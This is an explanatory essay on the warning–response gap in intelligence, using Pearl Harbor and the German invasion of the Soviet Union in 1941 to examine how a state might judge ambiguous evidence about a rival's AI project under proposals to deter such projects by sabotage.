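# Acting on ambiguous intelligence about a rival's AI: the warning–response gap

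## Warning, response and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The warning–response gap is the failure to act adequately on a warning. Scholars of intelligence and conflict prevention use the term for cases in which governments had notice of an attack, a massacre or an epidemic and did too little or acted too late. The gap now matters for AI policy too, because some strategists want states to deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A state that makes such a threat has to judge when a rival's project has become dangerous.

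Suppose a head of government receives several reports in one month. Satellite analysts have found an unusual concentration of AI chips at a rival's new site. A source inside the rival's main laboratory claims its systems now design better successors with little human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. Government scientists who follow the laboratory's publications see nothing out of the ordinary. Advisers add that if the source is right, the rival may be months from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that sabotage would only work before then. No report is conclusive. The leader can strike, wait or spend time finding out more.

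Here, a warning is a message to someone with the power to act that a danger may be coming, and a response is whatever that person then does about it. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, distinguish warnings from signs and indications. The chips in the example are a sign, and there is a warning only when somebody tells the leader what they may mean. Analysts often agree in advance on which observable signs, called indicators, to treat as evidence of a rival's preparations. Signals are the pieces of evidence that point to the real danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them.

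Strategic warning is notice that a rival may be preparing something dangerous, without exact time, place or form. Tactical warning is specific notice that the danger is imminent, such as when and where an attack will come. The difference affects what a leader can justify. Pre-emptive action answers an attack believed imminent, so it needs something close to tactical warning. Preventive action uses force or sabotage to stop a danger expected later, usually on strategic warning alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. That would have been preventive, as would sabotage of an unfinished AI project.

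A leader commits a false negative by judging a real danger absent or not acting on it, and a false positive by believing in or acting on a danger that does not exist. With the same evidence, a leader who demands less proof before acting will commit fewer false negatives and more false positives.

### From missing information to unheeded warnings

The first researchers to study surprise attacks blamed a lack of information. In her 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organization RAND, argued that this was only part of the explanation. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her thesis as Americans not seeing the signals amid the noise. *Strategic Surprise* (Barnea, 2025) adds that, in her account, concrete warnings were also lacking. Thomas Schelling's foreword to her book also considered the people who would have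 to respond. In a passage reproduced on the blog SKMurphy, he included among the causes of surprise the inability of individuals "to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

Later work examined the German invasion of the Soviet Union, the Chinese attack in Korea and the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. In those cases, Barnea writes, the victims had reliable intelligence and misread it. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Attack*, his 1982 study of mid-century cases, that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they receive, not because intelligence services fail to warn. Two years earlier he had complained that scholars kept asking how to collect better intelligence and neglected the harder problem of getting politicians to respond to the ample evidence they already had. In 1997 Alexander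 George and Jane Holl wrote of a "warning–response problem" in preventive diplomacy, the effort to stop conflicts before they turn violent.

This line of argument is weakened by hindsight, because an author who knows that the attack came also knows which reports were signals, and the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. A second group of scholars raised a related doubt about whether the warnings were any good. Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, treated the problem as one of persuasion, and Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, asked under what conditions a warning leads policymakers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilize for action. A warning can fail at any of these points, so the gap includes cases where a minister believes a report but cannot agree with colleagues on what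 to do, as well as cases where the minister never reads it.

Their cases run from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) reports that the literature tends to overestimate how many real warnings governments received and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many warnings were vague or hedged. The warners who succeeded tended to have a good track record and the personal trust of decision-makers, to understand their concerns and share their political outlook, and to accept some risk to their own careers. It also helped to recommend something the recipient could do that day, although a warner who recommends what leaders regard as politically impossible loses credibility.

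This advice is about being believed, and only one item on the list, the track record, has much to do with being right. A trusted adviser who shares the leader's outlook can convince the leader of a false alarm as easily as a true one. Meyer adds that in foreign affairs leaders often trust secret reports from human sources over expert judgment from open sources. In the example above, a leader with that habit would believe the source in the laboratory over the scientists who read its papers, whichever was correct.

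### Why leaders discount warnings

Some leaders never take in what they hear. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, note that decision-makers who have had a warning may still be surprised, because it came too early, because nearer threats filled their day, or out of hubris. The more general reasons for discounting a warning are these:

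- Fixed expectations: before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts saw the Communist build-up in Vietnam and still did not expect a major attack during the holiday.
- Deception: Russia presented its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises.
- Earlier false alarms: many in Britain still remembered in 2020, Meyer writes, that critics had accused the government of overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009.
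- The cost of responding: warnings reach leaders from every side, and they usually come with a request for money.
- Fear of provoking: in the months before the German invasion of 1941, as Azar Gat recounts in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Stalin forbade even border patrols that Germany might take as a provocation.
- Distrust of the messenger: officials learn to look for the interest behind a claim, and are prone to treat a warning as an attempt to manipulate them.

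None of these is foolish in itself. Most warnings of war do come to nothing, and some messengers do have an interest.

### Gat's tally of surprise attacks

Gat, an Israeli scholar, published his article with the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv in September 2024, eleven months after Hamas's attack on Israel. He defines strategic surprise narrowly, as surprise at the very beginning of a war, and counts 13 attempts at it in the 20th century, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. They include Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. All 13 achieved surprise. Gat maintains that the list is complete, and he contrasts these attacks with surprises attempted in the middle of a war, which sometimes fail.

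The finding is odd because in almost all of these cases the defender could see the attacker's forces gathering. Defenders took the buildup for a bluff meant to extract concessions, a show for the rival's own public, an exercise, or a defensive move by a rival who feared attack. Gat also infers that closed minds and groupthink cannot be the whole explanation, since the outcome never varied while the people and institutions did. That inference is weaker than he makes it, because the outcome would also be constant if every government shared the same failings. We would need cases in which warning worked to tell which explanation is right.

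Gat considers the objection that some failed attempts have been forgotten. He replies that historians know the century's wars too well for that, which seems fair for attacks that were launched. He also grants that an attacker can postpone if the defender looks ready, but still finds the unbroken record astonishing. This second objection is stronger than he allows. If a defender heeds a warning and mobilizes, the attacker may wait or give up. There is then no attack to count, so the best possible result of a warning would never appear among the 13.

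The 13 cases are all attacks, so they can reveal false negatives but not how often governments reacted to a threat that wasn't there. Judging what a massing army means also requires knowing how often armies massed and no war followed, and Gat himself says that reading a build-up as a bluff is correct in many cases. Suppose a visible build-up preceded all 13 attacks. If another 117 build-ups dispersed peacefully, a government that mobilized in response to every build-up would have done so unnecessarily nine times in ten. If only 13 dispersed, it would have done so half the time. Nobody knows how many build-ups ended peacefully, and whether it is wise to respond depends heavily on that number.

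Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, made the same point with parrots, in a passage that the INSS article quotes. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace every day. After thousands of peaceful days the blue parrot has an almost perfect record, and Zeira asked which parrot one would believe. The blue parrot knows nothing and will be wrong on the one day that matters, but its listeners cannot tell this from its record.

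Barnea, a research fellow at the University of Haifa, replied to Gat in 2025 with cases in which warning did work. He credits the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with predicting the fall of the Shah of Iran a year ahead, in time for Israel to stockpile oil. But *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (2025), by Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, lists Israel's services among those that the Iranian revolution surprised. The Ukrainian case of 2022 is firmer. American intelligence announced the Russian invasion days ahead and named a date that proved two days early, while Ukraine's leaders continued to believe that Moscow was bluffing. Gat calls this an exception to his rule, but it is also a nearly pure example of the warning–response gap, because the tactical warning was accurate and its recipient did not believe it.

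Cases like these are hard to classify as simply successes or failures, and Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes placing warning outcomes on a spectrum between the two. Barnea proposes weighing the probability of an attack against the harm it would do. He argues that by this standard, Israel should have raised its alert in the early hours of October 7, 2023, even though its officers thought an attack unlikely. A night's alert has only minor downsides. Sabotaging another power's AI project is a far more drastic precaution, so the same reasoning would require much more certainty.

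### Technological surprise

Most of what scholars know about surprise concerns surprise attack, which is different from technological surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They sort these surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they occur, and add that a single case may fit several categories.

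| Kind of surprise | What catches leaders unprepared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A breakthrough that overturns accepted science | Prions, in 1982: infection without DNA or RNA |
| Timing | An expected advance that comes early | The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949 |
| Novel application | A new use for an existing tool | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion | The speed or scale of adoption | Facebook as a main source of news |
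| Secondary effects | Consequences that surface years later | Asbestos and cancer |
| Compounding effects | Several technologies that act together | The internet, once people had smartphones |

A rival's AI breakthrough would most likely surprise governments by its timing, since they already discuss the possibility. Bar makes a related distinction between situational surprises, which leaders had considered but thought improbable, and fundamental surprises, which they had never thought possible. Pearl Harbor was a situational surprise, while the atomic bomb was a fundamental one for Japan, whose leaders knew of the technology but had dismissed it as infeasible.

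Warnings of technological surprise are harder to judge than warnings of surprise attack. An attack has a perpetrator with a plan, whereas a technology may upset the balance of power without anyone intending it. An attack also removes any doubt about the warning once it happens, but a laboratory advance may not. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that people often cannot tell a real breakthrough from an error at the moment of discovery, and that many celebrated claims do not survive independent testing. They expect academic papers, patents and commercial activity to give ample early warning of new technologies, if someone can sort through it all. This is plausible for published work. The Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model R1 shocked American policymakers in 2025 but surprised few AI researchers. However, a state seeking a decisive advantage in secret would have strong reason to stop publishing.

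Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, would require governments to judge this kind of evidence. Under MAIM, states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which may range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters, and the expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter such bids. The threat deters only if a state can distinguish such a bid from ordinary AI work early enough to sabotage it, so the proposal relies on espionage and also urges states to demand inspections.

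## Pearl Harbor, 1941: a warning received and the wrong danger guarded against

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, at about 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, December 7, 1941. The attack killed some 2,400 Americans and brought the United States into the Second World War. It surprised Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces that protected the base, although Washington had warned both men ten days earlier that Japan might soon begin a war.

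Official inquiries questioned both men and their superiors, so historians know unusually well who had which evidence. The Roberts Commission (1942), which President Roosevelt appointed, reported within seven weeks of the attack. The Army Pearl Harbor Board (1944), in *Critical Period*, reconstructed the two months before the attack from testimony and telegrams. The Joint Congressional Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) could also draw on postwar interrogations of Japanese officers. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, collects the committee's findings on intelligence.

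### The evidence and who had it

The main evidence reached American hands in the order below. Times are Honolulu times.

| Date, 1941 | Evidence | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24 to November 20 | Tokyo's requests to its Honolulu consulate for the positions of ships in Pearl Harbor | Army and Navy intelligence in Washington | Did not send them to Hawaii |
| November 27 | Warnings that talks with Japan had failed and war might follow | Kimmel and Short | Kimmel strengthened outposts to the south and west and ordered attacks on Japanese submarines near Oahu; Short guarded against sabotage |
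| December 1–4 | An early change of Japanese naval call signs; four carriers missing from radio reports | Kimmel | Accepted an estimate that the carriers were in home waters |
| December 3–6 | Japanese embassies and consulates burning their codes | Washington and Kimmel; Short's staff knew part of it | Kimmel did not tell Short; Short's staff discussed it and did nothing |
| December 6 | A tapped telephone call between Honolulu and Japan, in which the person in Japan asked about flights, searchlights and ships | Navy intelligence and Short | The Navy wanted linguists to study it; Short saw no cause for excitement |
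| December 6, evening | The first 13 parts of Japan's 14-part reply to American terms | Intelligence officers in Washington | Did not take them to the heads of the Army and Navy that night |
| December 7, early morning | An instruction to deliver the reply at 1 p.m. Washington time | General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, and Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations | Marshall sent a warning, which reached Short after the attack |
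| December 7, 6:30–7:12 a.m. | A small Japanese submarine off the harbor, which the destroyer Ward and a patrol plane sank | Naval staff at the base | Sent another destroyer to investigate; did not tell the Army |
| December 7, 7:02–7:20 a.m. | A radar contact with a large flight of aircraft 130 miles away | An inexperienced Army lieutenant | Took the planes for American ones and did nothing |

The diplomatic messages came from Magic, the American code name for decrypts of Japan's diplomatic traffic. Later writers call the September 24 request the "bomb plot" message because a bomber crew would want to know where each ship lay. On November 15, Tokyo followed up by asking for reports at least twice a week, at irregular times and with extra care over secrecy. American translators did not finish translating the follow-up until December 3.

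### Short's alert against sabotage

On November 27, Stark told Kimmel to consider his message "a war warning". He expected landings in the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The War Department's message to Short was harder to act on. It described hostile action as "possible at any moment" and ordered him to take whatever reconnaissance and other measures he thought necessary, but without alarming civilians or disclosing his intent. Washington also wanted Japan to commit the first overt act. Marshall was away at maneuvers that day, and several people had drafted the text. The Army board thought this might explain its "confusing and conflicting tenor".

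Within an hour Short ordered Alert No. 1, the lowest of his three alerts, which the Army's procedure defined as a defense against sabotage and uprisings "with no threat from without". Alert No. 2 added protection against attack from the air and sea, and Alert No. 3 sent every unit to its battle position. Under the first alert, airmen parked their planes close together in the open so that a few guards could watch them all. This helped protect the planes from saboteurs but left them highly vulnerable to air attack. Short also limited the radar stations to the hours from 4 to 7 a.m. The radar contact at 7:02 happened only because one soldier had asked to stay on for practice.

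Short had believed the warning and acted on it the same day. The gap between warning and response came from guarding against the wrong danger, which also made every later warning less useful. According to the extracts from the Roberts report in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, Army aircraft had to be ready to fly only after four hours' notice. The submarine was sighted 85 minutes before the attack, and the planes appeared on radar 53 minutes before it. Even if officers had read both correctly, they would have had too little time under the Army's schedule to get its fighters up, though they could have manned guns and scattered some planes. A commander who responds to a strategic warning with low readiness needs more tactical warning later, which he may not get.

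Short told the board that a higher alert would have interrupted training and the ferrying of bombers to the Philippines, and that he thought Washington mainly feared an incident with Hawaii's Japanese population. He also pointed to War Department messages about sabotage, but the board answered that he had chosen his alert before any of them arrived. He seems to have been preoccupied with sabotage even earlier. According to the board's record, Marshall had written to him twice in October to object to a plan that used airmen as guards against it.

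Washington had a chance to correct Short, who reported in one line that he had alerted his department "to prevent sabotage" and was in liaison with the Navy. Commanders in the Philippines, in Panama and on the West Coast, who had received similar messages, all reported stronger measures. Three officials or their offices marked Short's report as noted, but nobody replied. Short took the silence as approval, while the War Department assumed that he had taken the other necessary steps because it had warned him to.

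The same thing happened between the two services in Hawaii. Kimmel wrongly assumed that the Army was running its radar around the clock, and Short wrongly assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols. They met on November 27 and on December 1, 2 and 3, mostly to discuss the garrisons on Wake and Midway, but the Roberts Commission found that neither asked the other what he was doing about the warnings. Schelling's list of the causes of surprise, which SKMurphy reproduces, includes contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

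### What secrecy withheld

The Army and Navy had good reason to restrict Magic, since Tokyo would have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading its messages. The Army also doubted that its own codes were secure and sent no decrypts to Hawaii, although the Navy sometimes sent Kimmel paraphrases. General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, had the impression that the Navy would pass such material to Short. Stark and his war plans chief, Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, both thought Kimmel was receiving Magic, and in more than six months neither checked. Kimmel had asked Stark in February 1941 to settle who was responsible for keeping him informed.

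Restrictions on sharing the warnings did further damage. Washington told Short to share its November 27 message only with "minimum essential officers", and he read this narrowly. The Army board believed that the radar staff would have interpreted the planes very differently had they known that war was imminent.

Secrecy also slowed the last warning. On the morning of December 7, Marshall told his Pacific commanders that Japan was about to present what amounted to an ultimatum. He did not know the significance of the hour set for it, but told them to be on the alert. Stark had hesitated to send another warning because he thought the outposts were already alert and did not want to confuse them. The War Department's radio could not get through to Hawaii, so its signal officers sent the message by commercial telegram. It reached Honolulu 22 minutes before the attack, but Short's headquarters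 did not have the decoded text until 2:58 that afternoon. A scrambler telephone could ordinarily have connected Marshall and Short in 10 or 15 minutes. Short testified that Marshall had feared a leak and thought the telephone would take longer. The Roberts Commission blamed the delay on conditions beyond anyone's control, but the Army board found no justification for relying on a single channel.

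The code-burning reports cast doubt on Kimmel's and Short's claims that the decrypts would have saved the fleet. Nearly all the witnesses before Congress considered these reports the most significant evidence of imminent war to arrive between November 27 and December 6. Kimmel received such reports four times but told the committee he had not considered them vitally important. Short said they would have affected him more than anything else, but his staff had heard some of the same news, and witnesses disagreed about whether the staff had told him. The committee thought both men should have received the decrypts but declined to guess what they would have done with them.

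### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) argues that Washington had signals but that they were hard to recognize when they arrived. Americans could read Japan's most secret diplomatic codes and usually predicted its diplomatic moves. But a single intercept fits several explanations, and the analyst who reads it has many others to read, most of which point elsewhere. People choose among explanations partly by what they already expect, so a message about the expected attack gets attention while a message about an unexpected one looks like routine spying. Different offices also hold different pieces of the evidence and seldom compare them. After the attack, the competing evidence no longer seems relevant, and the few messages that fit the true explanation look like a plain warning. On this view, collecting more intelligence would not have been enough, because it would also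 have brought in more noise.

The messages the commanders received support her view. On October 16 the Navy thought war between Japan and Russia was a strong possibility. A few days later the War Department expected no abrupt change in Japanese policy. On November 24 the Navy warned that Japan might make a surprise move in any direction, and three days later it pointed to Southeast Asia. That last warning was right about Southeast Asia, since Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor and Borneo about a week later.

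The bomb plot message is the best test of her argument because it seems the plainest signal. Theobald, a retired admiral, claimed that no military intelligence organization could have studied it without seeing a plan for a surprise attack on the fleet. *The Question of Sabotage*, part of a cryptologist's later study of Magic, treats the failure to see such a plan as evidence of serious defects in American intelligence. The congressional committee, more cautiously, held that nobody could have concluded from these messages that Japan was planning to bomb the harbor, but that they showed special interest in the base and should have been sent to Hawaii. Japanese agents were also investigating naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila, so another inquiry about ships stood out less. After the war, Japanese officers attached little importance to the consulate's reports and did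 not list the ship positions among the information the attackers had used. If they were right, the message may have contributed little to the attack.

Hindsight can also exaggerate what people expected. In January 1941 Navy Secretary Frank Knox ranked air bombing first among the dangers to the fleet at Pearl Harbor, and in March two air commanders in Hawaii foresaw a raid without warning. An air attack on the base had been a standard scenario in fleet exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Army board inferred that the responsible officials had all expected an air attack and later denied it. But officials could rank a raid as the worst danger in a possible war without expecting one in December. Shortly after the November warnings, Kimmel asked his war plans officer about a surprise air attack, and the officer answered that the Japanese would never attempt it.

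### Dahl's objection

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl (2013), a former naval intelligence officer, compares failures with successes, a comparison that Gat's list of surprise attacks does not allow. He concludes that defenders prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to act on it, not when they have more imagination or better analysis. Broad strategic warnings rarely lead to action, because leaders can accept them and still wait another day. An essay published on the website E-International Relations, which draws on Dahl's book, counts most of the Pearl Harbor warnings as strategic, including Knox's letter.

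In Wohlstetter's account, analysts had much of the information they needed but could not pick it out, while in Dahl's they did not have it. Dahl's reviewers disagree about his position. One review from Air University Press says he rejects the conventional view that enough intelligence was available, while another from the same press says he concludes that information was available before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway. The first reading fits better with the book's emphasis on acquiring precise intelligence. Parker, in a volume of the *United States Cryptologic History*, offers some support for the view that too little intelligence was available. Japanese Navy messages that Americans left untranslated until 1945 showed the creation of a massive carrier strike force, which better analysis of Magic could not have revealed. However, Parker read those messages with hindsight, knowing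 where the carriers had gone.

Dahl's example of success is Midway, in June 1942. Codebreakers in Hawaii worked out that Japan would attack the island and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, believed them and had his carriers waiting. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025) adds that the intelligence officers knew exactly whom to warn, and that the recipient understood that responding was his job. The comparison is persuasive, but by June the country was at war, the fleet was on a war footing, and every officer remembered the December attack. These conditions make leaders more receptive, whatever the quality of the intelligence. The argument also risks circularity, since the easiest way to tell that a leader was receptive is that he acted.

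Dahl's second condition explains the morning of December 7 better than his first. The submarine at the harbor entrance and the large formation on radar were tactical warnings, though late, but the people who received them had no orders telling them to expect an attack. American commanders in the Philippines knew about Pearl Harbor about nine hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, and the Japanese still caught many American planes on the ground.

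The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) found that the two commanders were relying on timely tactical warning from Washington, while leaders there believed the November 27 message would make the commanders more vigilant and did not look closely at what they were doing. This illustrates Dahl's theory, because the strategic warning did not change the commanders' behavior very much, though the people who sent it thought it had.

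### Preparing for the worst

Dahl rejects the conclusion of the 1946 inquiry. Its members assigned the Hawaiian commands the "ultimate and direct responsibility" for failing to fight off the raid. They also found that intelligence and war plans officers in Washington had not handled Magic with the skill and imagination it warranted. With more imagination, they thought, someone should have identified Pearl Harbor as a likely target. The accusation is hard to assess because no senior officer did so, and Wohlstetter explains why.

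The committee's criticism of the commanders does not depend on such a prediction. Without knowing where Japan would strike, a commander could consider where an attack would do the most harm if he left the target unguarded. Army doctrine required this, and Short admitted to the Army board that a commander should prepare for the worst. Some precautions would have been easy to take. The Roberts Commission found that there were enough partly trained men to run the radar all day and enough aircraft for some distant patrols.

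The garrison could not keep all its defenses at full readiness for long. If Short had ordered full readiness after the October 16 warning, he would have had to sustain it for more than seven weeks, most of which would have looked like a false alarm. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, faults both commanders for waiting for certainty, but they also had no date on which to end an alert.

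The committee recommended that headquarters send its interpretation along with the intelligence. Short's message left the interpretation to him, and he took it to mean sabotage, which he had been worrying about since the summer. Kimmel, who had a more explicit warning, focused on submarines and his outposts in the west. Planners in Washington were watching Southeast Asia. All of them could believe they had acted on the warning, because "hostile action" with no stated form or place could have meant any of these dangers.

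## Barbarossa, 1941: a leader who feared that a response would bring on the war

Germany invaded the Soviet Union before dawn on June 22, 1941, in an operation code-named Barbarossa. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and the Soviet Union kept delivering raw materials to Germany until the invasion. By July 9, according to History News Network, German forces west of Minsk had captured more than 287,000 prisoners. The November warning to Hawaii had pointed to Southeast Asia, but the warnings Joseph Stalin received named the attacker, the border it would cross and, by the end, the day. He still kept his troops from manning their defenses, largely because he feared that visible preparations would start the war.

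### The warnings and their weaknesses

Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, mentions a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. This total depends on what qualifies as a warning. Steury doubts, for example, that German troop movements in July 1940 had anything to do with the invasion, although Murphy treats them as a sign of it. The total also leaves out the noise, and some reports contained both signal and noise. A passage on the website Weapons and Warfare, apparently from Stephen Kotkin's 2017 biography of Stalin, describes many Soviet intelligence reports that predicted both a war and an attempt at blackmail that might make war unnecessary.

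Alexander Hill's *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?* (2010) describes most of the main warnings. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, a popular account, adds one from Prague, and the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of documents, includes one from Sofia.

| Date, 1941 | Source | Report | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
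| April | Two agents in Berlin: "Korsikanets" in the economics ministry and "Starshina" at air force headquarters | Germany had firmly decided to attack | Neither could give a firm date |
| Spring | Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who posed as an ordinary German journalist | What the German ambassador and military attaché told him about a coming war | Secondhand; before May, no timing and no evidence of a firm decision |
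| April | Winston Churchill, the British prime minister | German tank divisions moving between Romania and southern Poland as events in Yugoslavia changed | Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war |
| April 17 | A German officer in Prague | An attack in the second half of June | Stalin thought it an English provocation |
| May 5 | Soviet military intelligence | 103 to 107 German divisions facing the Soviet Union | An army can threaten without attacking |
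| Late 1940 onward | Soviet border forces | More and more German reconnaissance flights | German officials offered innocent explanations |
| June | A telegram from Sofia | An attack on June 21 or 22 | Many earlier dates had passed |

Hill distinguishes the agents' reports, which Stalin could dismiss as hearsay or provocation, from the troops and aircraft, which Soviet observers could see for themselves. These sightings were much harder to explain away, but they were evidence of Germany's capabilities and didn't settle whether it intended to attack.

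The dates were the weakest part of the evidence. Hitler had not yet chosen a day when he ordered preparations for the invasion in December 1940, according to *Directive No. 21* (1940), published by German History in Documents and Images. He wanted the preparations complete by May 15 and later postponed the attack. A well-placed spy could therefore report a real German plan and still get the date wrong. Kotkin counts at least fourteen predicted dates, nearly all of which had passed by late June. The Russian historian Kirill Anderson adds in the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted one another. Stalin had good reason to distrust any particular date, but a missed date was weak evidence about whether the divisions at the border would eventually attack.

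### Reports that agreed with Stalin

Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarized the evidence for the leadership on March 20, 1941. He advised his readers to treat "rumours and documents" about an unavoidable war that spring as disinformation from British and German intelligence. Like Stalin, he expected Germany to attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. By May 5 he was reporting the divisions at the border and expecting more, so he did not hide the buildup. But Steury, following Murphy, says that he suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's preconceptions.

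Soviet officers had strong reasons to agree with Stalin. Golikov's predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin replaced him in 1940. By the time of the March summary, Golikov had seen Proskurov lose his post and had lived through the purges of 1937–38, when Stalin's police arrested or shot thousands of officers. Golikov prospered, while a firing squad shot Proskurov in October 1941.

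Bad news still reached Stalin. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security service, passed on his agents' reports of German plans right up to the attack. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, wrote in his memoirs that he had relayed much of Golikov's material himself. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, recalled spending half of each day on intelligence reports while he was also head of government, until May. Golikov's labels probably did harm by reinforcing Stalin's doubts about the warnings. When an intelligence chief calls warnings disinformation because he knows the leader thinks so, the leader may mistake his own opinion for independent confirmation.

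### The last week

On June 16, Fitin's service received another report from Starshina in Berlin. Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) reproduces a recollection, apparently Fitin's own, in which the message gave June 22 as the date of the attack. The text that Russian archivists later published gives no date, only a warning that Germany had finished its preparations and could strike at any time. Stalin called Fitin and his superior to a meeting on June 17. He wrote on the report that Starshina was "not a 'source', but a disinformer".

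On the night of June 21 a German sergeant major deserted across the border and told Soviet interrogators that the attack would begin in the morning. According to the historian Earl Ziemke, Zhukov and Semyon Timoshenko, the defense commissar, then brought Stalin a draft order for the first line of troops to man their border positions, but Stalin objected that the Germans might have sent the deserter to provoke that reaction. He substituted an order that told commanders to be alert for "provocative actions" and ready for sudden blows, but to take "no other measures" without special orders.

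The final text did allow some useful steps, such as secretly manning the border fortifications and dispersing aircraft before dawn. Headquarters finished sending it about half an hour after midnight, less than three hours before the attack, and many units did not receive it in time. Like the message to General Short in Hawaii, it both ordered readiness and restricted it. Stalin's objection to the deserter could also have defeated almost any warning, because if a provocateur would send a precise report, greater precision makes a report more suspicious.

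### Deception that confuses and deception that convinces

Hitler had warned in his directive of December 1940 that there would be serious political and military disadvantages if the preparations came to light. Germany could not hide more than a hundred divisions, so it gave false reasons for their presence. In February 1941, as Ziemke recounts, the German high command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, which simulated preparations to invade Britain from France and Norway. They allowed foreign governments to draw several wrong conclusions that Moscow would find somewhat reassuring, such as that Hitler was still undecided. Germany also spread the false story that the troops were there to extort concessions from Stalin, and that he would receive an ultimatum before any attack.

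Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that he had moved troops east to protect them from British bombers and to conceal his plans against Britain, and gave his word of honor that he would not attack. Steury grants that some may doubt the letters are genuine but finds them hard to dismiss. A reviewer on HistoryNet thinks Murphy's brief discussion of them raises more questions than it answers.

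The American scholars Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig divided military deception into two types, according to War on the Rocks. Ambiguity-increasing deception, or A-type, gives the victim several plausible possibilities. According to the US Army's deception manual, quoted by FAS, this should delay the victim's decisions or paralyze the victim. Misleading deception, or M-type, reduces ambiguity by building up one attractive but false explanation until the victim is certain of it. When good evidence finally arrives, a confused leader may welcome it because it settles the question, but a leader who is certain of the wrong answer will look for a reason to reject it, as Stalin did with Starshina and the deserter.

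Whaley, an American scholar of deception, argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that Hitler's campaign misled Stalin in this second way. Wohlstetter had explained surprise by the noise around the signals, but Whaley thought the Germans had replaced the noise with a clear, false account in which an ultimatum would precede any war. Stalin could wait for the ultimatum, and each day without one seemed to show that he still had time. Ziemke's evidence fits the first type better, since Shark and Harpoon suggested several conclusions at once. The campaign probably worked in both ways. The false explanations differed, but none required Stalin to man his defenses in June, so he did not have to decide which was correct.

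Whaley also examined 168 battles from 1914 to 1968. An editor's summary of his results accompanies a 1972 paper on warning by the American analysts Davis and Grabo, in *Deception*. The attacker achieved strategic surprise in 61 of the battles, and Whaley could attribute only four of those surprises to ordinary secrecy. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 percent of strategic surprises. Attackers who put more effort into deception may also have planned better in other ways, so the figure probably overstates the effect of deception alone. But it suggests that a defender should expect a false explanation for the visible evidence. For example, a rival that could not hide a large AI datacenter could falsely announce a commercial use for it.

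### Why Stalin believed the wrong explanation

The Israeli historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), gives the most charitable of the main accounts. He portrays Stalin as a calculating statesman who expected Hitler to make demands before fighting and suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into its war. That suspicion grew in May, when Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew alone to Scotland and Moscow wondered whether Britain and Germany were negotiating. Steury reports Gorodetsky's view that even the Soviet troops near the border were there as "a demonstration of force". Gat writes in the INSS article that Stalin saw the German buildup partly as pressure over the division of Eastern Europe, especially oil-rich Romania, and partly as a defensive move by a Germany that feared him.

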